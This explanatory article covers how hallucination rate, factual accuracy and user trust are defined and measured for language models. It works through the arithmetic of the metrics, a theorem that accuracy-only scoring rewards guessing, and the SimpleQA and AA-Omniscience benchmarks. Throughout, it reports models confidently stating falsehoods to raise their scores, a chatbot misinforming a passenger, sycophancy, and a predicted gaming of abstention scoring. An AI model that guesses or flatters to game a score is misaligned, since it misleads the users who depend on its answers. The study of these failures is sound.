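# Hallucination rate, factual accuracy and user trust as measures of generative AI

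## What the three measures are

Hallucination rate, factual accuracy and user trust are measures of how far people can depend on generative AI, meaning computer programs that produce text, images or other material on request. Programs that write text use language models, which learn statistical patterns from very large collections of writing. Factual accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly. Hallucination rate is how often a model states falsehoods, though some testers divide by different totals than others when they calculate it. User trust is a person's belief that a system's answers are dependable, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire.

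A model can lead on accuracy and still do badly on hallucination rate. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first for accuracy on the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of short factual questions, with 79% of questions right. Its net score, correct answers minus wrong ones per hundred questions, is 67, so it answered about 12 in every hundred wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, is therefore about 57% (12 of 21), though rounding in the published figures allows anything from 51% to 63%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, second on accuracy, has a hallucination rate of 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at a medium effort setting, has the lowest rate on the leaderboard, 4%. LFM3-1.7B has the third lowest, 8%, although it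 is so small by current standards that it presumably stores few of the facts such a test covers.

### What counts as a hallucination

The word "hallucination" came to AI from psychiatry, where it means a vivid perception without any external stimulus, according to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which presents a questionnaire on how reliable users find a model. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, trace its use for machine-written text to a 2017 study of programs that turn data into prose, and then to 2020 research on automatic summaries. They also find that the field has no single operational definition, meaning an agreed rule precise enough that two testers would count the same hallucinations in the same output.

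Published definitions of hallucination overlap but differ. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the term for plausible falsehoods. For example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar definition, "plausible yet nonfactual content". Norman and colleagues define a hallucination as a statement without qualifying language that a competent human expert judges incoherent, factually incorrect or unverified. Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use an even broader definition that includes confident output that is oversimplified, biased or sycophantic (telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth).

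Because of these differences, two teams could mark the same answers without error and publish different hallucination rates. Suppose a model correctly states, without qualification or a source, that voter registration in some state closes on a certain day. Kalai and colleagues would find no falsehood, but Norman and colleagues would have to record a hallucination, because their category of unverified statements includes answers that don't cite a source. If the model instead got the date wrong but added that the user should confirm it with the local election office, the date would be false, yet the qualifying language would put the statement outside Norman and colleagues' definition.

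Some critics want to drop the word "hallucination". *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* reports the philosophical objection that a model does not misperceive anything, since it is indifferent to truth, and Li and colleagues note that other writers have proposed "bullshit" as the better term. A tester does not have to settle what kind of failure this is. A working definition that covers most of the uses above is a plausible statement that a model presents as true but that is false or unsupported. To apply it, the tester must specify what the statement is checked against.

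### The document, the prompt and the world

A statement is factual if it agrees with the world, and faithful if it agrees with the document the user supplied, even if that document is wrong. *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, a 2025 survey, lists failures of factuality, failures of faithfulness and logical fallacies among its main classes of hallucination.

Suppose a company report misprints annual revenue as $41 million when the true figure is $14 million. A model's summary that gives $41 million is faithful to the report but false. A summary that gives $14 million, because the model had the right number from elsewhere, is true but unfaithful. A tester who checks summaries against the report will pass the first and fail the second, while a tester who checks against the company's accounts will do the reverse. Either check can be reasonable, depending on what the summary is for. A lawyer who wants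 a summary of a witness statement needs the witness's errors kept in, while an investor asking what the company earned needs the correct figure.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) opens with a harder case, in which a user supplies a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, which is true but ignores what the passage says. The paper proposes treating every hallucination as a mistaken internal model of a world that shows up in the output. One advantage of this definition is that testers can write questions whose right answers are fixed in advance. Someone still has to decide, before marking starts, whether to judge answers against the real world or the story.

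Norman and colleagues describe a leaderboard, run by the company Vectara, that computes hallucination rates from summaries of documents. Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", but its AA-Omniscience test supplies no documents. Vectara's percentage measures faithfulness and Artificial Analysis' measures factuality, so a model could score 5% on one and 50% on the other without contradiction.

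Researchers also distinguish intrinsic hallucination, which contradicts the prompt, from extrinsic hallucination, which contradicts the training data or external reality. Kalai and colleagues illustrate the intrinsic kind by asking how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The correct answer is one, but in ten trials DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. Anyone who has the prompt can catch that error. They can also catch a summary that misreports its source, since the source is part of the prompt. To catch an extrinsic error, such as a wrong date for Kalai's birthday, the reader needs a record from outside the conversation.

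The extrinsic category combines two standards that can conflict: agreement with the training data and agreement with the world. A model that repeats a myth common in its training data meets the first standard but not the second. Under some definitions, only output that is not grounded in the training data or the prompt is a hallucination, so the repeated myth is not one. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem in their mathematics by assuming that the training text contains no errors, so a false statement cannot be grounded in it. That assumption doesn't help users, and factuality tests sensibly mark the myth wrong.

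### Counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

The arithmetic is simplest for short factual questions, because each reply falls into one of a few classes. Let *c* be the number of correct answers, *w* the number of wrong answers and *a* the number of abstentions, such as "I don't know". Three imaginary models, each asked 100 questions, show how much the usual measures can differ.

| | Formula | Model A | Model B | Model C |
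|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | *c* | 60 | 45 | 90 |
| Wrong answers | *w* | 36 | 1 | 9 |
| Abstentions | *a* | 4 | 54 | 1 |
| Accuracy | *c* / (*c* + *w* + *a*) | 60% | 45% | 90% |
| Wrong-answer share | *w* / (*c* + *w* + *a*) | 36% | 1% | 9% |
| Hallucination rate | *w* / (*w* + *a*) | 90% | 1.8% | 90% |
| Accuracy when attempted | *c* / (*c* + *w*) | 62.5% | 97.8% | 90.9% |
| Net score | 100 × (*c* − *w*) / (*c* + *w* + *a*) | 24 | 44 | 81 |

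Models A and C have the same hallucination rate, 90%, although A gives four times as many wrong answers. The rate excludes questions a model gets right and is the share of wrong answers among the rest. A failed to answer 40 questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 36 of them, while C failed on 10 and gave wrong answers to 9. The wrong-answer share measures how many wrong answers a person gets after asking each model 100 questions, which is 36 from A and 9 from C.

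The rate can even rise while a model improves. Suppose B's developers teach it the answers to 50 of the 54 questions on which it abstained, and change nothing else. It now has 95 right answers, 1 wrong and 4 abstentions. Its hallucination rate has risen from 1.8% to 20%, although it makes no more false statements than before. A model with 99 right answers, 1 wrong and no abstentions would have a rate of 100%, the worst possible. The equal rates of A and C also do not show that the two would behave alike on the same question, because C's ten failures are probably the hardest questions on the test, while A's forty include many that C answered correctly.

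The hallucination rate is still useful because it isolates the tendency to guess, which accuracy does not measure. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the test, found that xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (at its high effort setting) tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but had hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. The hallucination rate covers only the 61% of questions that each model did not answer correctly, so Grok 4 gave wrong answers to about 39% of all questions and GPT-5 to about 49%.

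Jackson and colleagues use the formulas in the table but add a class for partially correct answers, such as "25" when the reference answer is 24.8. These answers count in the denominators but not in any numerator. A model can therefore lower its hallucination rate by giving slightly imprecise answers where it would otherwise have been wrong, just as it can by abstaining.

Even specialists can confuse the denominators. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, then credits Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview with 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate. Correct and incorrect answers cannot add up to 142% of the total. The figures make sense with the denominator that Jackson and colleagues use, which is the number of questions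 not answered correctly. Out of 100 questions, that number is 46, and 88% of 46 is about 40 wrong answers. Subtracting 40 from 54 gives 14, close to the net score of 13 that the article also reports.

Accuracy when attempted leaves out abstentions, so a model can score higher by answering selectively. B reaches 97.8% by abstaining on more than half the test. Net score counts every question, but it assumes that one wrong answer exactly cancels one right answer. A model that abstained from every question would score 0, and Jackson and colleagues point out that this would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested, since only three scored above zero. C beats B comfortably on net score, but a heavier penalty for errors could reverse the order, and the right penalty depends on how much an error harms the people using the system.

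Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and measuring it requires information that the table does not contain. If a model attaches a confidence *q* to each answer, perfect calibration means that P(correct | stated confidence = *q*) = *q* for every value of *q* the model uses. For example, four in five of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A common way to measure miscalibration is to group answers into bands of similar confidence, find the gap in each band between average confidence and the share correct, and average the gaps, weighting each band by its number of answers.

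A model can be well calibrated in this sense and still be wrong often. If it states 45% confidence in every answer and gets 45% of them right, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. The word also has looser and narrower uses. Jackson and colleagues use it for abstaining at the right moments, although their formulas don't include stated confidence. Kalai and colleagues use it for the probabilities that a model assigns to whole texts after its first stage of training, and note that a model with no knowledge of the language could meet their condition.

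### Five things called trust

Li and colleagues describe a passenger who asked Air Canada's chatbot about special discounts. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could apply for reimbursement after flying. A researcher could measure several quite different things in an exchange like that, and people call all of them trust.

If a researcher asks such a passenger how far he trusts airline chatbots, on a scale from one to seven, his reply is a stated attitude. It isn't about any particular answer, so it can't be checked against the airline's refund rules. If the researcher asks whether the answer about reimbursement was correct, his reply is the perceived accuracy of that answer. A researcher who knows the rules can check this belief, but the rating alone shows only how accurate the answer seemed to him. A false answer may get a high rating because it is well written. Questionnaires on perceived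 reliability have the same limit, but they fill a gap. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* argues that technical research has counted hallucinations with growing precision but left largely unmeasured how users perceive them.

Reliance is what the passenger does with the answer. He may buy the ticket, call the airline to check, or disregard the answer. Reliance can differ from attitude, since someone who says he deeply distrusts chatbots may still act on a chatbot's answer when checking would take an hour on hold. An acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether the accepted answers were right, either. A user who accepts everything has the same acceptance rate with any model, but takes in 9 errors per hundred questions from model C and 36 from model A. To account for this, the researcher has to separate right answers from wrong ones. Accepting a wrong answer is then over-reliance, and rejecting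 a right one is the opposite mistake.

Satisfaction and preference depend least on whether a reply is true. A thumbs-up, or a choice between two replies, records what a user liked. A passenger might well prefer a clear, polite offer of a refund after the flight to an accurate refusal, and the rating would not show that the offer did not exist. A system can therefore score high on satisfaction while being sycophantic.

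Trustworthiness is a property of the system, not the user. A system is trustworthy if its answers deserve reliance, which surveys of users cannot establish. The evidence has to come from how often the system is wrong, how often it abstains when it should, and whether its expressions of confidence track its errors. Trustworthiness and over-reliance both depend by definition on whether the answers are true, while stated attitude and satisfaction do not.

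Confusing trust with trustworthiness makes claims that need evidence sound obvious. Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations "undermine trust". Hallucinations make a model less trustworthy almost by definition, but the claim that they make users trust it less is a prediction that could be wrong, because a falsehood nobody notices won't lower anyone's trust score on a questionnaire.

Li and colleagues worry about an "accuracy paradox", in which a system that comes closer to factual authority may encourage uncritical reliance, so that users don't check for the remaining errors. As a rough illustration from the table, a user who believes everything from C ends up with 9 false beliefs per hundred questions. A wary user of A would have to catch more than 27 of its 36 errors to end up with fewer. On these numbers, greater accuracy could leave people worse informed, but only if they went from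 checking very effectively to not checking at all. The argument is stronger where a single accepted error does great damage. Li and colleagues also have in mind harms that a count of false beliefs would miss, such as people encountering a narrower range of views.

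## The mathematical argument that scoring rewards guessing

A model that guesses when it doesn't know the answer raises its hallucination rate, but it can also raise its accuracy. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses this to explain why models go on stating falsehoods. The paper appeared in *Nature* and revises the 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. It proves that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word of a vast body of text, should produce falsehoods even if the text contains none. Later training (post-training) could remove them, but the paper argues that developers compare models on tests that reward guessing. This argument combines simple arithmetic with an account of how companies develop models, and that account is less well supported than the theorem about pretraining.

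### Errors from pretraining

The theorem connects writing a text with a seemingly easier task, judging whether a text is valid. It starts with a finite set of plausible texts, divided into valid texts, V, and errors, E. For hallucination, E contains every plausible text with at least one falsehood. A pretrained model gives each text a probability, and its error rate *e* is the total probability it gives to E. The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors.

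Now imagine a true-or-false exam. Half the items are valid texts, drawn with the frequencies of the training text, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Nobody trained the model for this exam, but its probabilities can supply the answers. The rule is to call a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and to call it an error otherwise. If *m* is the share of items that the rule misjudges, then

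*e* ≥ 2*m* − |V|/|E| − *δ*

The term |V|/|E| is tiny when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The term *δ* is a form of miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution. When both terms are small, the model's error rate is at least about twice the rate at which the rule misjudges texts.

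The factor of two comes from the design of the exam. Each error above the threshold makes up 1/(2|E|) of the exam, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is more than twice that share. The rule also misclassifies valid texts below the threshold. If these make up a share *s* of the exam, they make up 2*s* of the training distribution, and a calibrated model must put about that much probability below the threshold. Valid texts below the threshold can account for at most 1/|E| each, or |V|/|E| in total, so the rest of that probability falls on errors.

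The bound can be very close to a model's actual error rate, as in the case of a birthday missing from its training data. Of the 365 possible statements, one is true and 364 are false. A model with no information about the date gives each one a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the rule classifies every date as an error. That is wrong for the true date, which makes up half the exam, so *m* is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so *δ* is 0. The bound is then 1 − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

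A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors. It wouldn't contradict the theorem, because putting all its probability on one reply that is much rarer in the training text would make it badly miscalibrated. Pretraining discourages such miscalibration because it minimizes a loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the text that actually comes next. At a minimum, scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down can't lower the loss, so *δ* is 0. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's plots showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that trains a model by rewarding some outputs over others.

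### Facts that appear once

A second theorem replaces the exam with a quantity that researchers can count in the training data. It covers arbitrary facts, meaning that each question has one right answer, chosen at random, and the answers to other questions give no clue to it. Let *N* be the number of training examples and *r* the number of questions answered exactly once in them, divided by *N*. With a probability of at least 99%,

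*e* ≥ *r* − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The authors' example is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The correction terms lower that figure somewhat. For a calibrated model and a billion examples, the guaranteed minimum is about 19%, but for a million examples it is only about 8%.

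The number of facts that appear only once in the training data serves as an estimate of how many never appear there, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* completes the proof by noting that an answer missing from the training data cannot have influenced the training. The answer can therefore be treated as if it were chosen at random afterward, so no training method can beat chance on it.

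Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not remove the problem. The supplement constructs a calibrated model that comes close to the minimum error rate. It memorizes every answer it has seen. On an unseen question, it abstains as often as the training distribution does and otherwise guesses. Its abstentions therefore reflect what the writers of the text didn't know, which may differ from what the model hasn't learned.

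The bound is uninformative for facts that recur, such as the capitals of countries, which models rarely get wrong. But references to books and articles also recur, on authors' web pages and in other publications, and models often invent them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is a poor model, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. They also prove a bound for poor models. For example, a program that uses only the last two words, "out of", can't determine whether a sentence about losing one's temper should end "her mind" or "his mind", so across both versions it is wrong at least half the time. However, a poor model is only a general explanation for invented references, and it doesn't predict how many a particular model will produce.

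Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the link between hallucination and facts seen once in training, using models simple enough to control. They trained programs that predict each item from the one before it on 10,000 film records, and varied the share of facts that appeared once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, hallucination rose from about 0% to about 50%. This is half the rise the share alone would suggest, but miscalibration also rose, and the bound subtracts miscalibration from the share. Miao and Kearns then deliberately made models miscalibrated by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which cut hallucination by up to 40%. The cut was statistically significant in six of eight configurations. These results support the direction of the relationship, but its size varied considerably between models. The reviewers named on the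 published paper were Kalai and Vempala, who proved the original bound.

Vempala, who co-wrote the *Nature* article, calls hallucinations "inevitable" in Georgia Tech's November 2026 profile *The Mathematics of AI Safety*. Yet in a 2025 talk on his work with Kalai and colleagues, he said that post-training could in principle eliminate hallucination. The two remarks are compatible if "inevitable" refers only to calibrated pretrained models. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. The theorems therefore leave open why models still hallucinate after post-training, which the argument about scoring addresses.

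### Why guessing wins under plain accuracy

Under plain accuracy, a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. A model with a probability *q* of being right earns *q* points on average by answering and none by abstaining, so answering gives the higher expected score whenever *q* is above zero. If it guesses 1,000 birthdays at random, it will get about 3 right and 997 wrong on average. Compared with abstaining, guessing raises its accuracy on those questions by 0.3 percentage points, and the wrong answers don't lower its score.

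OpenAI's example compares two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues gave one set of results in OpenAI's 2025 announcement of the preprint, and the *Nature* article contains a rerun. The hallucination rates and net scores below are calculated from the published shares.

| | GPT-5-mini, 2025 | o4-mini, 2025 | GPT-5-mini, rerun | o4-mini, rerun |
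|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Hallucination rate | 33% | 99% | 25% | 97% |
| Net score | −4 | −51 | −5 | −56 |

The older model, o4-mini, has higher accuracy in both runs, although it gives roughly three or more times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. Deducting even a tenth of a point for each wrong answer puts GPT-5-mini ahead in both runs.

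The paper reviews how common such scoring is in ten benchmarks that were prominent on leaderboards in mid-2025, including GPQA (difficult science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine grade each item as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, where a grader model marks replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Even there, a reply that doesn't help the user may get 3 or 4, while a fair reply containing hallucinations may get 5 or 6. The ten benchmarks were chosen for their prominence, so they are not a survey of the field, and the paper mentions that some less prominent tests do accept "I don't know" as an answer.

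*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the same lack of credit for admitting uncertainty in four other well-known benchmarks (MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K), but notes that the incentive to guess is stronger in some than in others. In a multiple-choice test with four options, blind guessing earns a quarter of the points on average. When a model has to write a program or work out a number, a blind guess earns almost nothing, so guessing helps only if the model has some idea of the answer.

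### The threshold for answering

Let a wrong answer cost *L* points, while a right one still earns 1 and an abstention 0. The expected score from answering is then *q* − *L*(1 − *q*). This is above zero when *q*(1 + *L*) > *L*, so the model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds

*t* = *L*/(1 + *L*)

| Penalty *L* | Threshold *t* | Expected score at *q* = 60% | Expected score at *q* = 80% |
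|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 |

A model with 80% confidence should therefore answer when the penalty is 3 and abstain when it is 9. (The preprint misprints the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2.) A tester can create the same incentives without negative marks. Adding *L* to every score and dividing by 1 + *L* gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and *t* for an abstention. A penalty of 3 is thus equivalent to 75% credit for "I don't know".

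Exams have long used penalties for wrong answers. India's JEE engineering entrance exam penalizes or has penalized them, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues propose two changes in how testers apply penalties to language models. The first is to add them to the main benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test carries little weight beside many accuracy scores. The second is the open rubric, which states the scoring rule in the question itself so that a single model can adjust and do well at every penalty. If testers hide the penalty, a model that suits a penalty of 1 will guess too often for a penalty of 9, and only a perfect model can be best at both.

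The effect on the two OpenAI models was large. When GPT-5-mini was told that only correct answers earned credit and that it should make its best guess, it abstained on 1.5% of questions, down from 63.2%. It answered 21.8% of questions correctly, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini under the same instruction, so it now led on accuracy as well.

### The case study with four frontier models

The next experiment tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method for reducing hallucination. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers. (The instructions for the code, *Reproducing the experiments*, list GPT-5.2 in place of GPT-5.) The method was a consistency check in which each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the first answer stood, and if not,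 the reply became "I don't know".

Each cell in the table gives the result without the check and then with it. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores by subtraction.

| | Correct, no rubric | Wrong, no rubric | Net score, no rubric | Net score, penalty of 1 stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 43 → 52 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 5 → 28 | 18 → 30 |
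| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 2 → 21 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 7 → 14 | 14 → 17 |

With no rubric, the check removed far more wrong answers than right ones, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1, 3 or 9, the check improved every model's score. Even without the check, stating a penalty of 1 helped, most of all for Grok 4, whose net score rose from 2 to 22.

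The check also improved accuracy by one or two percentage points per model when the rubric stated that there was no penalty. This gain is weaker evidence about rubrics than it may seem, because the procedure was different. Abstaining would have been pointless, so the model picked the better of its two answers, and a developer could do the same without any rubric. The comparison at a penalty of 1 is more informative, because the check raises scores there whether or not the prompt states the penalty. The penalty alone is therefore enough to make this check worth adopting, and the open rubric also gives the model a chance to adjust its own guessing.

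At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the prompt stated the rule. A model that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher. With *c* right answers and *w* wrong ones, a negative score means that *c* − *Lw* < 0, which is equivalent to *c*/(*c* + *w*) < *t*. The models were therefore right on fewer than 75% of the questions they answered at a penalty of 3, and on fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. They generally abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough to avoid a negative score.

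### Scoring a stated probability

A tester could instead ask for a probability with each answer and score that. The Brier score, which forecasters use, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, a stated probability of 30% gives an expected score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. A stated probability of 90% gives an expected score of 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.9² = 0.57. Stating the true probability always gives the best expected score, so overstating confidence makes the expected score worse. The tester also learns more than whether the model's confidence was above a single threshold.

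But the Brier score rewards a model for stating its confidence accurately, even when its answers are wrong. A model whose answers are all false, and which states 0% confidence in each, gets a perfect 0. A model that states 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time gets 0.16, which is worse. Kalai and colleagues make this objection to calibration error, the confidence measure reported with Humanity's Last Exam. They add that some users ignore warnings of low confidence, so withholding a doubtful answer may protect them better than labeling it.

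The two approaches are closely related. Suppose a model answers whenever its stated probability exceeds a threshold *t*, and a tester gives credit *t* for abstaining and averages the model's score over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The average is (1 + accuracy − Brier score)/2, where accuracy is the share of the model's best guesses that are right. The model that is always wrong now gets 0.5 and the one that is right 80% of the time gets 0.82. Testing at many stated penalties therefore rewards both knowledge and accurate confidence without requiring the model to produce a number.

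### Do benchmarks cause the guessing?

The arithmetic shows that guessing raises a model's expected score when only accuracy counts. It doesn't show that benchmarks are why today's models guess, and in the 2025 announcement Kalai and colleagues write that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". They propose an indirect effect, in which developers choose data, methods and finished models by their scores. Testing this would require training otherwise identical models toward different scoring rules, and the *Nature* article reports no such experiment. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes the related criticism that the theory names both a lack of knowledge and a reward for answering as causes without separating them empirically.

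OpenAI's own example counts somewhat against a strong version of the claim. The company released GPT-5-mini even though its predecessor was more accurate on SimpleQA, so accuracy on that test evidently did not determine the decision to release it.

There is better evidence that rewards in training can change how often models guess. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for saying "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This makes the mechanism plausible, but no one has tested how far public leaderboards determine the rewards that companies use.

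*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) disputes the remedy, arguing that a language model cannot detect when it lacks grounds for an answer, so rewarding abstention cannot teach it when to abstain. The rerun on SimpleQA suggests otherwise. When not told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered 36.8% of the questions and got 43% of those right. When told to guess, it answered another 61.7%, but the share of all questions it got right rose by only 5.8 percentage points. If its accuracy on the other questions stayed about the same, it was right on only about 9% of the questions it had earlier declined. Its abstentions were therefore a good guide to what it didn't know, whatever mechanism produced them. The negative scores at high penalties do support the weaker claim that abstention will never be perfectly reliable.

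### Who sets the penalty, and who wants to hear "I don't know"

The best model can change with the penalty. Model C leads model B by 63 points to 42 at a penalty of 3 in the imaginary example in the table of measures above, but B leads by 36 to 9 at a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues accept that the right penalty depends on the use, since a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for an elevator. They reply that stating the penalty makes the grading fair even if the number is arbitrary, and that testers can use several. They also concede that people rarely state a penalty when they ask a question. A model could do well on every test with an open rubric and still guess too freely in ordinary conversation, so tests without a rubric remain necessary.

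Users may also prefer a system that always answers. KRWG (2026), a public radio station in New Mexico, objected in a summary of a *Science* news story that abstaining would be financially devastating for an AI company, because users would soon move to a platform that gave them a definite answer, even a wrong one. In the same summary, Hao Peng of the University of Illinois predicts that models trained to say "I don't know" will game the scoring too. The case study shows how that could happen, since at high penalties a model could have beaten all four frontier models by never answering.

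Open rubrics partly answer the worry about users, because a model that adjusts to a stated penalty doesn't have to abstain at a fixed rate. A company could set a low confidence threshold for trivia and a high one for medical questions. A model can also express uncertainty without refusing, for instance by answering "sometime in autumn" when it doesn't know the exact date, although a test that sorts replies into right, wrong and abstained handles such answers badly.

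The *Nature* article includes no experiment with users, so it does not test whether they would really leave. On the 2025 figures, someone who switched from GPT-5-mini to o4-mini would get 2 more right answers and 49 more wrong ones per hundred SimpleQA questions. That would appeal only to someone who doesn't notice most of the errors or doesn't mind them. If many users are like that, companies will have a commercial reason to build models that guess, even if every leaderboard penalizes wrong answers.

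## Tests made of short factual questions

OpenAI released SimpleQA, the test on which GPT-5-mini and o4-mini differed sharply, in 2024, and it set the pattern for later tests of what language models know without looking anything up. Each question has an answer of a few words, which a grader model can compare with a reference answer, so marking thousands of replies is cheap. The people who write such tests usually pick questions that models get wrong, which affects every rate the tests produce.

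### Writing the questions

OpenAI paid people to write the questions in SimpleQA. Each question needed a single answer that wouldn't change over time and a web page to support it. The writer then looked at four answers from OpenAI's models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one answer was wrong. A second person answered each question independently, and OpenAI dropped those on which the two people disagreed.

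The grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A reply is correct if it contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer, even if it hedges. It is not attempted if it neither gives the reference answer nor contradicts it.

OpenAI estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions had a wrong reference answer or some other fault. These faults matter more as models improve. If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that answers every question truthfully has an accuracy of 97% and a hallucination rate of 100%, because the grader marks all of its apparent failures as wrong answers. In 2025 Google researchers released SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 questions, after finding wrong reference answers, near-duplicates and an uneven mix of topics in the original.

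For AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues used an AI agent instead of human writers to produce 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the sciences, including engineering and mathematics. Jobs in these fields account for 44% of US wages. The agent took facts from authoritative publications, turned them into questions, and revised or discarded any that were ambiguous or depended on one particular text. For example, it drafted a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Many cases do, so it revised the question to specify the Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because the date has little to do with knowledge of Python.

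Jackson and colleagues also tried each question on models from many laboratories and used the results to keep the set difficult. This is fairer than SimpleQA's method, which favored questions that one company's models got wrong. An agent can also add new topics quickly, and people only need to review its work. But the agent makes mistakes, and Artificial Analysis later had to correct some of the questions.

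### Running and marking AA-Omniscience

The models get no documents and no tools, such as web search. The prompt tells them that abstaining is better than answering wrongly and that they should answer only if they are confident. This is stricter than the net score, which rewards any answer that is more likely right than wrong. A model that is 60% sure would raise its expected net score by answering, although few people would call it confident. A model that follows the instruction closely can therefore score lower than one that follows it loosely.

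The grader uses four grades: correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke, and the reference answer is 24.8. The grader marks a reply of 28.0 as incorrect, but marks the question as not attempted if the model replies that it can't be certain without checking a table.

Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because it agreed with human markers more closely than three alternatives, including GPT-5. Artificial Analysis has changed graders twice since then and now uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In its tests of long office projects, the firm divides the marking among three companies' models to reduce bias toward any one family, but AA-Omniscience has a single grader. Comparing a short answer with a reference leaves little room for favoritism,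 but telling "partially correct" from "incorrect" takes judgment. A grader that chose "partially correct" more often would lower a model's hallucination rate without changing its accuracy.

### The launch results of November 2025

The table shows four of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rates.

| | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Accuracy when attempted |
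|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39 | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49 | 44% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31 | 54% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22 | 42% |

Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8, although it answered slightly fewer questions correctly than Grok 4 and GPT-5. Per hundred questions, it gave 3 fewer right answers than GPT-5 but 18 fewer wrong ones.

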